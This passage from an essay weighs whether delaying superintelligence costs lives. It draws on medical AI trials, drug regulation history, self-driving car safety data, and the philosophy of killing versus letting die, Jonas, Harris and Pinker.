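Clinical trials can have the same effect. Each trial needs doctors, money and volunteers who have the disease. If AI identifies promising drugs faster than hospitals can test them, a queue forms, and a year without new candidates mostly shortens the queue.

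The gene-editing tool CRISPR illustrates the problems of manufacture and cost. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could program it to cut DNA at a chosen place. British regulators approved the first treatment based on it, Casgevy, in November 2023. Casgevy treats sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, and its American list price is $2.2 million per patient. Technicians must edit each patient's own stem cells, and the patient needs chemotherapy before doctors can put the cells back. How many hospitals are equipped to provide such a treatment, and how willing insurers are to pay for it, may determine how many people benefit in the early years.

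Getting treatments to patients can take even longer. Doctors have had effective drug combinations against HIV since 1996, but worldwide AIDS deaths kept rising until about 2004, largely because most patients lived in countries that could not afford the drugs. Antibiotics have cured tuberculosis since the mid-twentieth century, but it still kills more than a million people a year. Those deaths also lower the first fraction, because patients who can't get an old cure may not get a new one either.

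Bostrom recognizes these obstacles, writing that AI systems just short of human-level general intelligence are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach people around the world. His simpler models nevertheless assume that death rates fall as soon as someone successfully launches superintelligence. An accelerationist could defend this assumption by arguing that superintelligence might predict a drug's effects well enough to make most trials unnecessary, and might also build the factories. In that case, the wait for superintelligence would be almost the only thing delaying the cures, and the third fraction would be close to 1.

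### What AI has delivered in medicine

Some of the best trial evidence is about finding disease rather than curing it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with an AI system that rated the scans and sent most of them to a single radiologist. Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read.

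Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have become dangerous. The researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which tend to be aggressive. In *The Lancet* in early 2026, they reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was no worse than the usual method, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers have not shown that AI reduces deaths from breast cancer. The AI is also a specialized image reader, which companies could keep improving under a ban on superintelligence.

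AI has also helped design drugs. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) describes a 12-week trial of the drug with 71 patients. By the end, patients on the highest dose could exhale an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could exhale 20 milliliters less. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

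Other candidates have failed. In 2025 the company Recursion dropped a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, which it had found with the help of AI, because longer-term results did not confirm the early signs of benefit. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of trials, well above the usual rate. That phase mainly tests safety and is easier for drugs with good chemical properties. Only about 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to work, and this is close to the usual rate. The samples were small, but the results suggest that AI has become good at designing molecules and is not yet good at predicting which ones will help patients.

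In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery at a much earlier stage. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents running on its model Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look, work that would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed that in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for one of these enzymes sits beside short, repeated pieces of DNA, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism".

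Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but said they do not demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments, and Anthropic published the results before other scientists had reviewed them.

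Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in Copenhagen, also disputes the credit. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing. They used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared key findings with it in the process. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, but claims credit for recognizing the pattern beside it. Mestre says his team had made that discovery more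 than a year earlier.

The count of deaths caused by delay depends less on where Claude got the idea than on when people would have had it anyway. If Mestre is right, scientists would have learned of the system before long without Anthropic's search. His team also used Claude, however, so its work is not a clean example of what people can do without AI. If Anthropic is right, AI saved weeks or months of searching and perhaps found something that people would have missed for years. Either way, any treatment would still need the kind of testing that took CRISPR more than a decade.

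### Patients who die while regulators wait

Critics of drug regulators made a similar argument about delay long before anyone applied it to AI. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and the public blames the regulator. If the regulator takes two extra years to approve a drug that would save 5,000 people a year, 10,000 patients die of the disease they already had, but few people connect their deaths with the delay. Economists such as Alex Tabarrok conclude that regulators have an incentive to be too cautious.

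The American rules are in large part a response to the opposite error, allowing a harmful drug to be sold. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, who reviewed drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. In countries where companies sold it, women who had taken it while pregnant gave birth to more than 10,000 children with severe defects. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this law had more than halved the number of new drugs without keeping many ineffective ones off the market.

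But a treatment that seems certain to help can turn out to kill people. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. Researchers then tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

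Both errors kill patients, so researchers can weigh one against the other. Under the usual standard, a drug that does not work has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. A looser standard lets more useless drugs through but rejects fewer good ones. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which standard would do the least total harm to patients with each disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, the best standard allowed a chance of about 24–28%, so the usual one is much too strict. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it allowed 1.2–1.5%, so the usual one is too loose. Deaths caused by delay are therefore a good reason to approve some drugs faster, but not all.

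### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars raise the same problem in a form researchers can measure. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND asked how many people would die if regulators kept these cars off the road until they were nearly perfect. They modeled 500 possible futures, which differed in factors such as how fast the cars improved, how fast people adopted them and how safe ordinary cars became.

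RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. By 2035 they are about 90% safer, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million American lives. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt them faster, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than without the 20-year delay.

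The early cars save more people partly because they are already slightly safer than human drivers, and partly because they improve as they cover more miles and give their developers more situations to learn from. Introducing them early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the short run in most of them.

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Counting every death at that rate for 20 years would give about 740,000. Kalra and Groves's figure is lower, mainly because people would take decades to switch to the new cars and even a nearly perfect car would not prevent every death.

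Kalra did not conclude that companies should release the cars as soon as they are slightly better than people. She warned that a crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and thought the right time was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a self-driving car company, and said that he had no influence on the report.)

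Something like this backlash happened in 2023. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business the following year. But the industry survived because Alphabet's Waymo continued to expand.

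Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

Waymo has an interest in these figures, but independent researchers have also found large reductions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, published a study called *Rise of the machines* in July 2026. Waymo must report even slight contact, while human drivers often do not call the police. To make the crashes comparable, the researchers counted only those that the police would probably have recorded, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over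 about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study also found that Waymo's cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle.

Part of the difference in injuries may arise because driverless cars often travel without passengers, which leaves nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the severity of driverless and human crashes across several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Jang looked only at how severe crashes are, not at how often they happen. Waymo replies to such objections that airbags go off whether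 or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes have also fallen by 82%.

Waymo's crash figures also call for caution because they compare its cars with all drivers, including drunk ones, and leave out freeways. Low crash rates do not rule out particular dangers. In November 2026 federal regulators opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

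Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to tell whether its cars reduce deaths. Slightly more than one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over Waymo's whole distance. Even though the cars have carried passengers for years, estimates of how many lives they have saved are still inferred from injuries and airbag deployments.

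### Why superintelligence is harder to count

Researchers can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on the same streets, and patients who take a drug with patients in the same trial who take a placebo. They can't make this kind of comparison for superintelligence, because there would be no separate world without it to serve as a control.

Mistakes with cars and drugs are also limited. A drug harms only the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw a drug or take a fleet of cars off the road, as California did with Cruise. This makes it reasonable to start small and learn from experience, which is why RAND's case for early introduction is so strong. If a superintelligence escaped human control, its makers might not be able to correct their mistake.

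Kalra and Groves also assumed the cars would be at least slightly safer than human drivers from the start. If some of their 500 futures had included a car that could kill everyone, early introduction would not have been the better choice in all of them. Accelerationists who cite self-driving cars as a precedent need some reason to think superintelligence would be similarly safe when it arrives.

Tests might help settle the question of delay, but they would have to be very precise. In one of his models, Bostrom supposes developers test a system repeatedly before they deploy it. He assumes the tests can usually tell a terrible system from one that is "not obviously terrible", but can't reliably tell a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% risk. On the full count of deaths, the case for a one-year delay depends on whether it lowers the risk by more than 0.76 percentage points, a difference too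 small for such tests to detect.

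## Whether delaying a cure wrongs those who die waiting

An exact count of the people who die during a delay would not show that anyone had wronged them. Suppose a government pauses AI for two years, and a woman dies of cancer a few months before an AI finds the cure. Cancer killed her, but the government may have killed her too, or let her die, or made a sad but reasonable choice. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how to tell these apart, mostly with examples about drowning children, runaway trolleys and safety nets.

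### Killing and letting die

Most people think that pushing a man into a river is worse than failing to throw him a rope. Philosophers call this the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think this difference doesn't matter in itself. They don't have to decide whether a pause in AI development kills patients or lets them die, and can compare the results of pausing with those of going ahead. But they also have to say that blocking a cure is no worse in itself than declining to pay for one, which would make nearly everyone with money to spare as guilty as a regulator who blocks a cure.

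The British philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person affects the chain of events that leads to the harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, she thought that people do harm when they start such a chain, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They merely allow harm when they fail to interrupt the chain, or when they remove an obstacle that would have interrupted it. Officials who impose a pause do not start anyone's cancer, and keeping a cure from a patient is closest to removing an obstacle, so on Foot's account they allow deaths but do not kill.

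Warren Quinn distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's most direct contribution to the harm. If that contribution was an action, the person did the harm, and if it was a failure to act, the person usually only allowed it. An official who sends inspectors to shut down a laboratory working on a cure has acted, so on Quinn's account the official seems to have done harm to the patients who die waiting.

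Foot and Quinn agreed that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Doing harm violates a negative right, which is a right against interference, while allowing harm violates at most a positive right to others' help. Quinn argued that negative rights must be stronger if people's bodies are to be their own. If others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. This reasoning gives more protection to the people a runaway AI might kill than to patients waiting for a cure. A developer who risks strangers' lives because patients stand to gain more treats the strangers in the way Quinn objected to. A patient who has to wait suffers a terrible loss, but nobody has treated her body as belonging to the community.

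A regulator can still be to blame for deaths it only allowed. James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Rachels thought that Jones was no better than Smith and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Quinn answered that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that unjustified acts of either kind can be equally bad. Smith and Jones have no justification. An official who held up a cure to protect a friend's business would be in much the same position as Jones, whether the delay counted as killing or as letting die.

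One can also accept the distinction and still think that large numbers can outweigh it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan asked whether the way someone acts on one occasion could matter more than a whole human life. His doubt is much harder to dismiss when tens of millions of lives are at stake, as they are on the higher estimates of lives lost to delay.

### Stopping someone else's rescue

A pause is harder to classify than the bathtub cases because somebody else is trying to help. McMahan imagined a person who leaps from a burning building. A firefighter sets up a self-supporting net and runs off to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy then snatches the net away, and the jumper dies. Although the fall caused his death, nearly everyone would say that the enemy killed him. In another of McMahan's examples, a man learns that because of a misunderstanding his accountant is about to give away a tenth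 of his income to save people in a remote village. When he phones to stop the payment, he lets the villagers die but does not kill them.

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, explained the difference partly by the state of the aid. Withdrawing aid is killing if the aid was complete, already working, and able to continue without further effort, but letting die if it was still in progress and needed more from the person who withdrew it. He also thought it matters who supplied the aid. The man was stopping his own money, while the enemy took away the firefighter's net.

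On this test, a company that abandons its own search for a cure lets patients die rather than killing them, because the search needed years more effort and the company was supplying it. A government that forbids the search is harder to classify. The cure is not yet protecting anyone, which counts against calling the ban a killing. But the government stopped other people's effort, so it did more than withdraw its own help.

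Frances Kamm's account raises a similar difficulty. She argues that letting die is often easier to justify than killing for two reasons: the victim loses only life that the agent's help would have provided, and saving the victim would impose on the agent. Both reasons apply to the company. The first does not apply to the government, because the patient loses life that the company's help, not the government's, would have provided. The second applies to the government only if AI is dangerous, because leaving the company alone would then impose a risk on the citizens the government represents.

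Other philosophers think that such cases are neither doing nor allowing harm. Matthew Hanser puts them in a separate category, "preventing people from being saved". He thinks this is morally equivalent to letting die, other things being equal, but worse if the person withholding the resources the victim needs does not own them. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland hold that people should sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier to harm than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. An AI pause fits this middle category better than either of the usual ones. Its supporters therefore need a stronger justification than someone who declines to fund research, but a weaker one than someone who poisons a patient.

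### Three ways a patient can miss a cure

The following three cases are imaginary. They all take place in a country where a fatal disease is common.

- **The fund manager.** She has enough money for one project and spends it on schools. The laboratory she turned down would have found a cure.
- **The corrupt official.** A finished cure is on its way to a hospital by truck. He orders the police to turn the truck back because the manufacturer has refused to bribe him.
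- **The safety inspector.** She stops the same truck after engineers warn her that there is a one-in-ten chance of its tank bursting and releasing a gas that would kill everyone in the towns along the road. Some patients die while the engineers check the tank.

Hardly anyone would call the fund manager a killer, although she may have made a poor choice. The corrupt official is morally close to the enemy who took away the net. The inspector seems to have done the right thing if the danger is real and the check takes no longer than necessary. She would be much more to blame if she held the truck for ten years over a one-in-a-million risk.

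An AI pause most closely resembles the inspector's decision, because it is meant to protect people from the thing that might carry the cure. But the inspector stops a cure that already exists, while a pause stops people from building something that might produce one. With AI, the patients would also be in danger if a system escaped control, as if they lived in the towns along the road. And the inspector has engineers' estimate of the danger, while experts disagree widely about the danger from AI.

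People who disagree about these facts will compare a pause to different cases. An accelerationist who thinks the danger is imaginary will compare it to officials turning back a truck for no good reason. A skeptic who doubts that AI will cure anything will think it is more like the fund manager's decision, in which the loss is uncertain and nobody had a claim to the money. Deciding which case a pause resembles therefore requires first estimating how likely the cure and the catastrophe are, and whether the extra time would reduce the danger.

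The patients' need does not automatically entitle the truck driver to set off, either. Kamm imagines someone driving five people to a hospital for anti-venom before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches their town. A healthy person is blocking the road, and the driver may not run this person over, even though the five will die without the anti-venom. Kamm's driver would certainly kill someone, whereas the truck driver would only put people at risk. Whether anyone may impose such a risk without consent is a further question.

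A developer has an even stronger reason to hold back a system it has already set running. Suppose someone has poisoned a teapot and can either warn the person about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Nathan Hanna thinks the poisoner must give the warning, because otherwise the poisoner will have killed someone. Similarly, a company that has released a dangerous system may have to contain it before looking for cures, even if the cures would save more people.

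### A harm or a lost benefit

After Bostrom posted his paper on superintelligence on the forum LessWrong in 2026, commenters argued about whether preventing a cure counts as a harm. One accelerationist wrote that if he were dying of cancer and someone stopped a cure from arriving in time to save him, that person would have harmed him, even if they called it a "foregone benefit".

A critic answered that patients sue a factory that gives them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure or an agency that turns down a grant. The accelerationist replied that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient, and that governments would likewise use force to stop AI companies. The critic agreed that the patient is harmed but thought that force was not the reason, because a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms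 the patient. The critic added that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but the people the scientist might have cured still can't sue.

Lawsuits are an imperfect test, since American law protects federal agencies from many suits over policy decisions, whether or not those decisions hurt people. The accelerationist made a similar point, saying that the death mattered, not who was legally liable. The critic then conceded that someone who dies suffers a harm, but blamed the disease rather than the regulator. The critic still worried that calling the death a "harm" holds a policy's supporters to a higher standard, because people demand more justification for harming someone than for failing to help. The critic preferred to say that a pause has a cost in lives. This wording is a better starting point, because both sides can accept it before settling who is to blame.

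They disagreed partly because they used different baselines. Whether a policy leaves someone worse off depends on what outcome it is compared with. Suppose a woman learns in 2030 that she has cancer. Without a pause in AI development, AI would produce a cure in 2033 and she would live until 2055. With a pause, she would die in 2034, a year before the cure. Compare her with a healthy man who would live until 2060 with a pause, but whom an AI would kill in 2033 without one.

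| Baseline | The woman who dies during the pause | The man whom the AI kills |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened if officials or developers had decided differently | Loses 21 years | Loses 27 years |
| How the person was before the decision | Worse off, because of her disease | Worse off, because of the AI |
| A world in which nobody builds such an AI | Loses nothing, since she dies in 2034 anyway | Loses 27 years |

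The accelerationist on LessWrong used the baseline in the first row. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which has the advantage of counting the woman's lost 21 years as a harm. But *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists, as one of the main objections, that the account makes it mysterious how harming people differs from failing to benefit them. The fund manager's patients would also have lived if she had decided differently, so on this account she harmed them too. An accelerationist who wants to blame regulators but not everyone who declines to fund research needs another principle, perhaps one about the use of force.

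The second row uses a historical baseline. One recent defense of this approach, *What it means for an event to harm*, assumes that an event doesn't cause an outcome just because the outcome would not have happened without it. On such a view, the pause didn't necessarily harm the woman even if she would have lived without it. The pause must also have caused her to get worse, and the more obvious cause is her cancer.

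The man is worse off in every row, which helps explain why people find it easier to blame a reckless developer than a cautious regulator. If he is also ill and would have died in 2034 anyway, the AI shortens his life by only a year. Bostrom argues that everyone is in a similar position. He says "the baseline is not safe" because, without superintelligence, disease and aging will kill everyone now alive. He compares developing it to surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The comparison is a good reason to count the risks of life without AI, but it does not show that refusing the surgery wrongs anyone, because surgeons usually operate on one patient who has agreed to the risk.

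People's answers can also depend on how a choice is worded. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first program would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. These were the same two programs, but only 22% chose the first. Saying that a million people would die because of a pause may therefore get a different reaction from saying that AI would save a million.

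Kamm doesn't think such experiments undermine the distinction between doing and allowing. In her snake example everyone stands to lose a life, yet killing the person in the road seems wrong. Her baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. With that baseline, the woman can say that the government intervened, and the man can say that the developers did.

### What the word "murder" would require

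Andreessen's charge of murder is much stronger than the claim that a pause harms patients. In English law, a person commits murder by unlawfully killing someone with intent to kill or seriously injure. A jury may find this intent if death was virtually certain to result from the person's actions and the person knew it. Many American states also treat some killings that show extreme indifference to human life as murder. Although Andreessen's accusation was moral, the legal conditions are a useful guide to what makes murder worse than other wrongs.

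A pause would be like murder only if AI could have saved people who died without it, blocking AI counted as killing them, and the officials had a murderer's state of mind. The last condition is separate from the second because people can kill unintentionally, as some drivers do, and can intentionally let someone die, as Jones did.

Supporters of a pause do not intend patients to die. The pause would serve its purpose just as well if every patient recovered for some other reason, whereas Jones's plan would fail if his cousin survived. Supporters do know that many people will die during the pause, but they don't know how many of them AI would have saved.

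Uncertainty about who will die, or whether anyone will, does not always excuse the person who causes the deaths. Someone who bombs a crowded station can be guilty of murder without knowing who the victims will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a poisoner has still killed if a dose with a 20% chance of failing turns out to work. If an official was sure that AI was safe and about to cure cancer, but blocked it to win an election, not knowing who would die would be no excuse, and it would be at least arguable that the official had committed murder.

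An official who sincerely believes, on good evidence, that AI might kill everyone is in a very different position. Even if the belief turns out to be false, the official resembles the inspector who stopped a truck that was safe after all. It would be more suitable to accuse the official of negligence, if they never looked into how many patients might die, or of indifference, if they kept the pause in place after the reason for it had gone.

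The same conditions apply to developers. A developer who launched a system believing it had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would not intend anyone's death, but might show extreme indifference to human life. If the system did kill everyone, there would also be less doubt about whether the developer had killed them, because the deaths would come from something the developer made.

### Whether medical progress is a duty

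Accelerationists can argue that people have a duty to find cures and that a pause stops them from fulfilling it, without having to show that delay amounts to killing. Singer's principle about the drowning child is the most natural basis for this argument, because it applies no matter who or what caused the disease.

But the rescuer in Singer's pond example can see the child and knows what to do, while someone who funds research may be paying to look for a cure that doesn't exist. Singer's principle also implies that people should do whatever would prevent the most suffering at an acceptable cost, which may not be AI. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that some malaria programs save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price a billion dollars would save 200,000 people, although in practice the price would rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out. An investor who appeals to Singer needs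 to show that a billion dollars would do more good if spent on AI than on programs like these.

In a 1969 essay on whether society may press people to volunteer for medical experiments, the philosopher Hans Jonas denied that there is a general duty to make medical progress. He called progress "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment" and wrote that there is nothing sacred about its pace. He argued that slower progress against a disease is hard on the people who have it but would not threaten society, whereas giving up important moral values to progress faster would.

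Jonas made an exception for emergencies. He thought a society can't let an epidemic go unchecked but can keep flourishing with its usual number of deaths from cancer and heart disease. *Beyond voluntary consent* (Fethe, 1993) defended Jonas's claim that people have no obligation to volunteer for experiments outside widespread emergencies.

Jonas and Bostrom disagree about whether ordinary death is an emergency. Bostrom compares it to a fatal illness for which humanity needs surgery, while Jonas would have seen it as part of the normal human condition. Jonas's view is hard to explain to someone who is dying, since her illness is just as deadly even if it is common. But if ordinary death is an emergency, then people have always lived in one, and an emergency that never ends can't justify permanently suspending the rules people live by.

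Daniel Callahan, co-founder of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, took Jonas's side in *What Price Better Health?* (2003). He criticized the "research imperative", his term for the drive to pursue medical research as if it were a duty that could override other moral concerns. He considered research a great good but worried that this attitude led people to dismiss ethical objections, raise false hopes and excuse high drug prices. He also thought medicine should concentrate on preventing early deaths instead of fighting a war against death that it can't win. This last argument would not persuade people who expect superintelligence to stop aging.

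The British philosopher John Harris reached the opposite conclusion in *Scientific research is a moral duty* (2005). He argued first that people who could prevent serious harm at a reasonable burden to themselves, and don't, share responsibility for the harm. Research prevents serious harm, so people ought to support it and sometimes take part in it. He also argued that everybody benefits from vaccines and drugs that earlier volunteers helped to test, and that it is unfair to accept these benefits while leaving the work to others.

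Sandra Shapshay and Kenneth Pimple replied in 2007 that taking part in research is an imperfect duty, one that leaves people free to choose when and how to fulfill it. Someone who helps others by working in a soup kitchen does not also have to join a clinical trial. Harris's argument from fairness faces an older objection from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who denied that people owe something in return for benefits they did not seek. A child who receives a vaccine, for example, never agreed to give anything back.

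Even if Harris is right, his conclusion gives limited support to faster AI. He argued for research whose risks and burdens to participants are reasonable. A superintelligence that might kill people would put everyone at risk, much as if the whole world were in a trial. And people could fulfill the duty Harris describes by working on specialized medical AI or on making powerful systems safe, and most proposals for a pause would allow both.

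### Pinker and the bioethicists

In August 2015, when some scientists were calling for a moratorium on certain uses of CRISPR, the psychologist Steven Pinker told bioethicists to "get out of the way". His Boston Globe article, *The moral imperative for bioethics*, cited an estimate that humanity lost 2.5 billion years of life to early death and disability in 2010, about a third of the total possible. He wrote that even a one-year delay in introducing an effective treatment could mean death, suffering or disability for millions.

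Pinker also argued that caution would achieve little. In his view, people can't predict technology more than a few years ahead, so policies based on distant dangers are likely to do more harm than good. He added that medical advances come slowly, and that researchers can deal with foreseeable harms as they arise. He accepted that patients and research subjects need protection from identifiable harm, but thought existing safeguards were ample.

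Pinker's argument about delay applies to AI as well as to CRISPR, but the rest of his case does not transfer so easily. If nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead, forecasts that AI will cure most diseases are as doubtful as forecasts that it will kill everyone. Pinker acknowledged that this ignorance "cuts both ways". He also relied on medical progress being slow, comparing it to Sisyphus pushing his rock uphill rather than a runaway train. People who fear superintelligence think it could be the runaway train and might leave no time to deal with its harms as they arise.

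CRISPR has since led to the sickle cell treatment Casgevy. But in 2018, three years after Pinker's article, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned him for exposing the girls to unknown risks without a medical need, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The safeguards did not stop him, although the harm was limited to a few children.

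Many bioethicists disagreed with Pinker, according to Nature News' *Bioethics accused of doing more harm than good* (2015), though the article also led some to reflect on their own field. In *The Moral Imperative for Bioethics*, Sokol called the suggestion surprising. He had sat on several ethics committees and recognized that many scientists waiting for a committee's approval probably feel as Pinker does.

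Matthew Beard replied to Pinker in The Conversation's *Bioethics is a moral imperative* that being an authority on science does not make someone an authority on ethics. In the same publication's *Locking horns over bioethics*, another writer thought Pinker was largely correct but agreed with Beard that he was making moral assumptions of his own. The Incidental Economist's *Steven Pinker is right about biotech and wrong about bioethics* called it ironic that he had attacked bioethics with a poor bioethical argument. This criticism is fair, because the claim that saving lives matters more than dignity or social justice is itself an ethical claim that needs examining.

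The most useful reply to Pinker for the AI debate came from the bioethicist Fernandez Lynch (2015). In *Pinker on the Moral Imperative for Bioethics*, she called his demand overbroad but liked the idea of changing the default, so that people would welcome a scientific advance unless they had strong reason to worry about it. An accelerationist could accept this rule for AI, and so could many people who want a pause, since they believe there is strong reason to worry. But the rule would require supporters of a pause to produce their evidence, and it would protect AI tools that nobody has good reason to fear.

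### Faster cures or cures for more people

A duty to help others might require people to share a technology more widely instead of developing it faster. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI. (Gabriel works for the AI company Google DeepMind.)

The Chamberlen family of barber-surgeons in London developed the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. Forceps could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. Doctors elsewhere took them up only after the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar design in 1723. Mothers died for a century because they could not get an invention that already existed, and faster research would not have helped them. By contrast,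 when the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, Volvo let other manufacturers use the design for free. The belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base one of their five arguments on beneficence. They rely on the principle that people should do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice, which is less demanding than the view that everyone must always do the most good possible. They think companies with a powerful technology are often in a position to do such good by sharing its benefits.

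Building advanced AI takes a great deal of money and effort, so one might object that its cost is not minor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that cost should be judged relative to the potential gain, though they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters too. Their reply concerns costs to developers, such as money and work. An accelerationist could extend it to the risks of speed, arguing that these are minor compared with the cures. But even if a person must make a large sacrifice to help others, it doesn't follow that they may impose one on strangers.

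Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also consider Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of scientific advancement. Patients might have a right to AI if it became necessary for decent health care, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that most current uses do not yet meet this condition. A patient can more easily claim a share of an existing drug than claim that others must invent one by a certain date.

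Their conclusion is about who should benefit from a technology and doesn't settle how soon it should arrive. They describe the claim as pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, and they accept that people may need to limit sharing knowledge that could also do great harm. They suggest that developers could then still provide useful services without releasing the dangerous knowledge behind them.

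Someone who cares about saving lives has reason to want cures to arrive early and reach many people, but wider access can matter more than speed. Suppose a cure would save a million people a year if it reached everyone who needed it, but it reaches only a fifth of them. Introducing it one year earlier would save 200,000 more people. Doubling its reach would save 200,000 more people every year, or two million over ten years. Speed matters more by comparison if access would soon widen anyway, and if the people working on speed could not have worked on access instead. But a company that cites dying patients as a reason to oppose a one-year delay, and then prices its cure higher than most of them can afford, is not acting on the duty it claims to have.

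## What people alive today stand to gain or lose

Someone who thinks nobody owes strangers a cure can still ask whether superintelligence would be good for people alive today. Bostrom gives the most detailed answer. He sets aside questions of duty and asks which launch date would give existing people the longest and best lives.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Some critics, including the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks surgery is the better comparison, because people who refuse to play Russian roulette are safe, but people who refuse superintelligence are not. His example is a patient with severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with the risk of a fatal attack growing a little every day. Surgery carries a much higher risk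 of dying on the operating table, but if it works, the patient can expect many healthy years.

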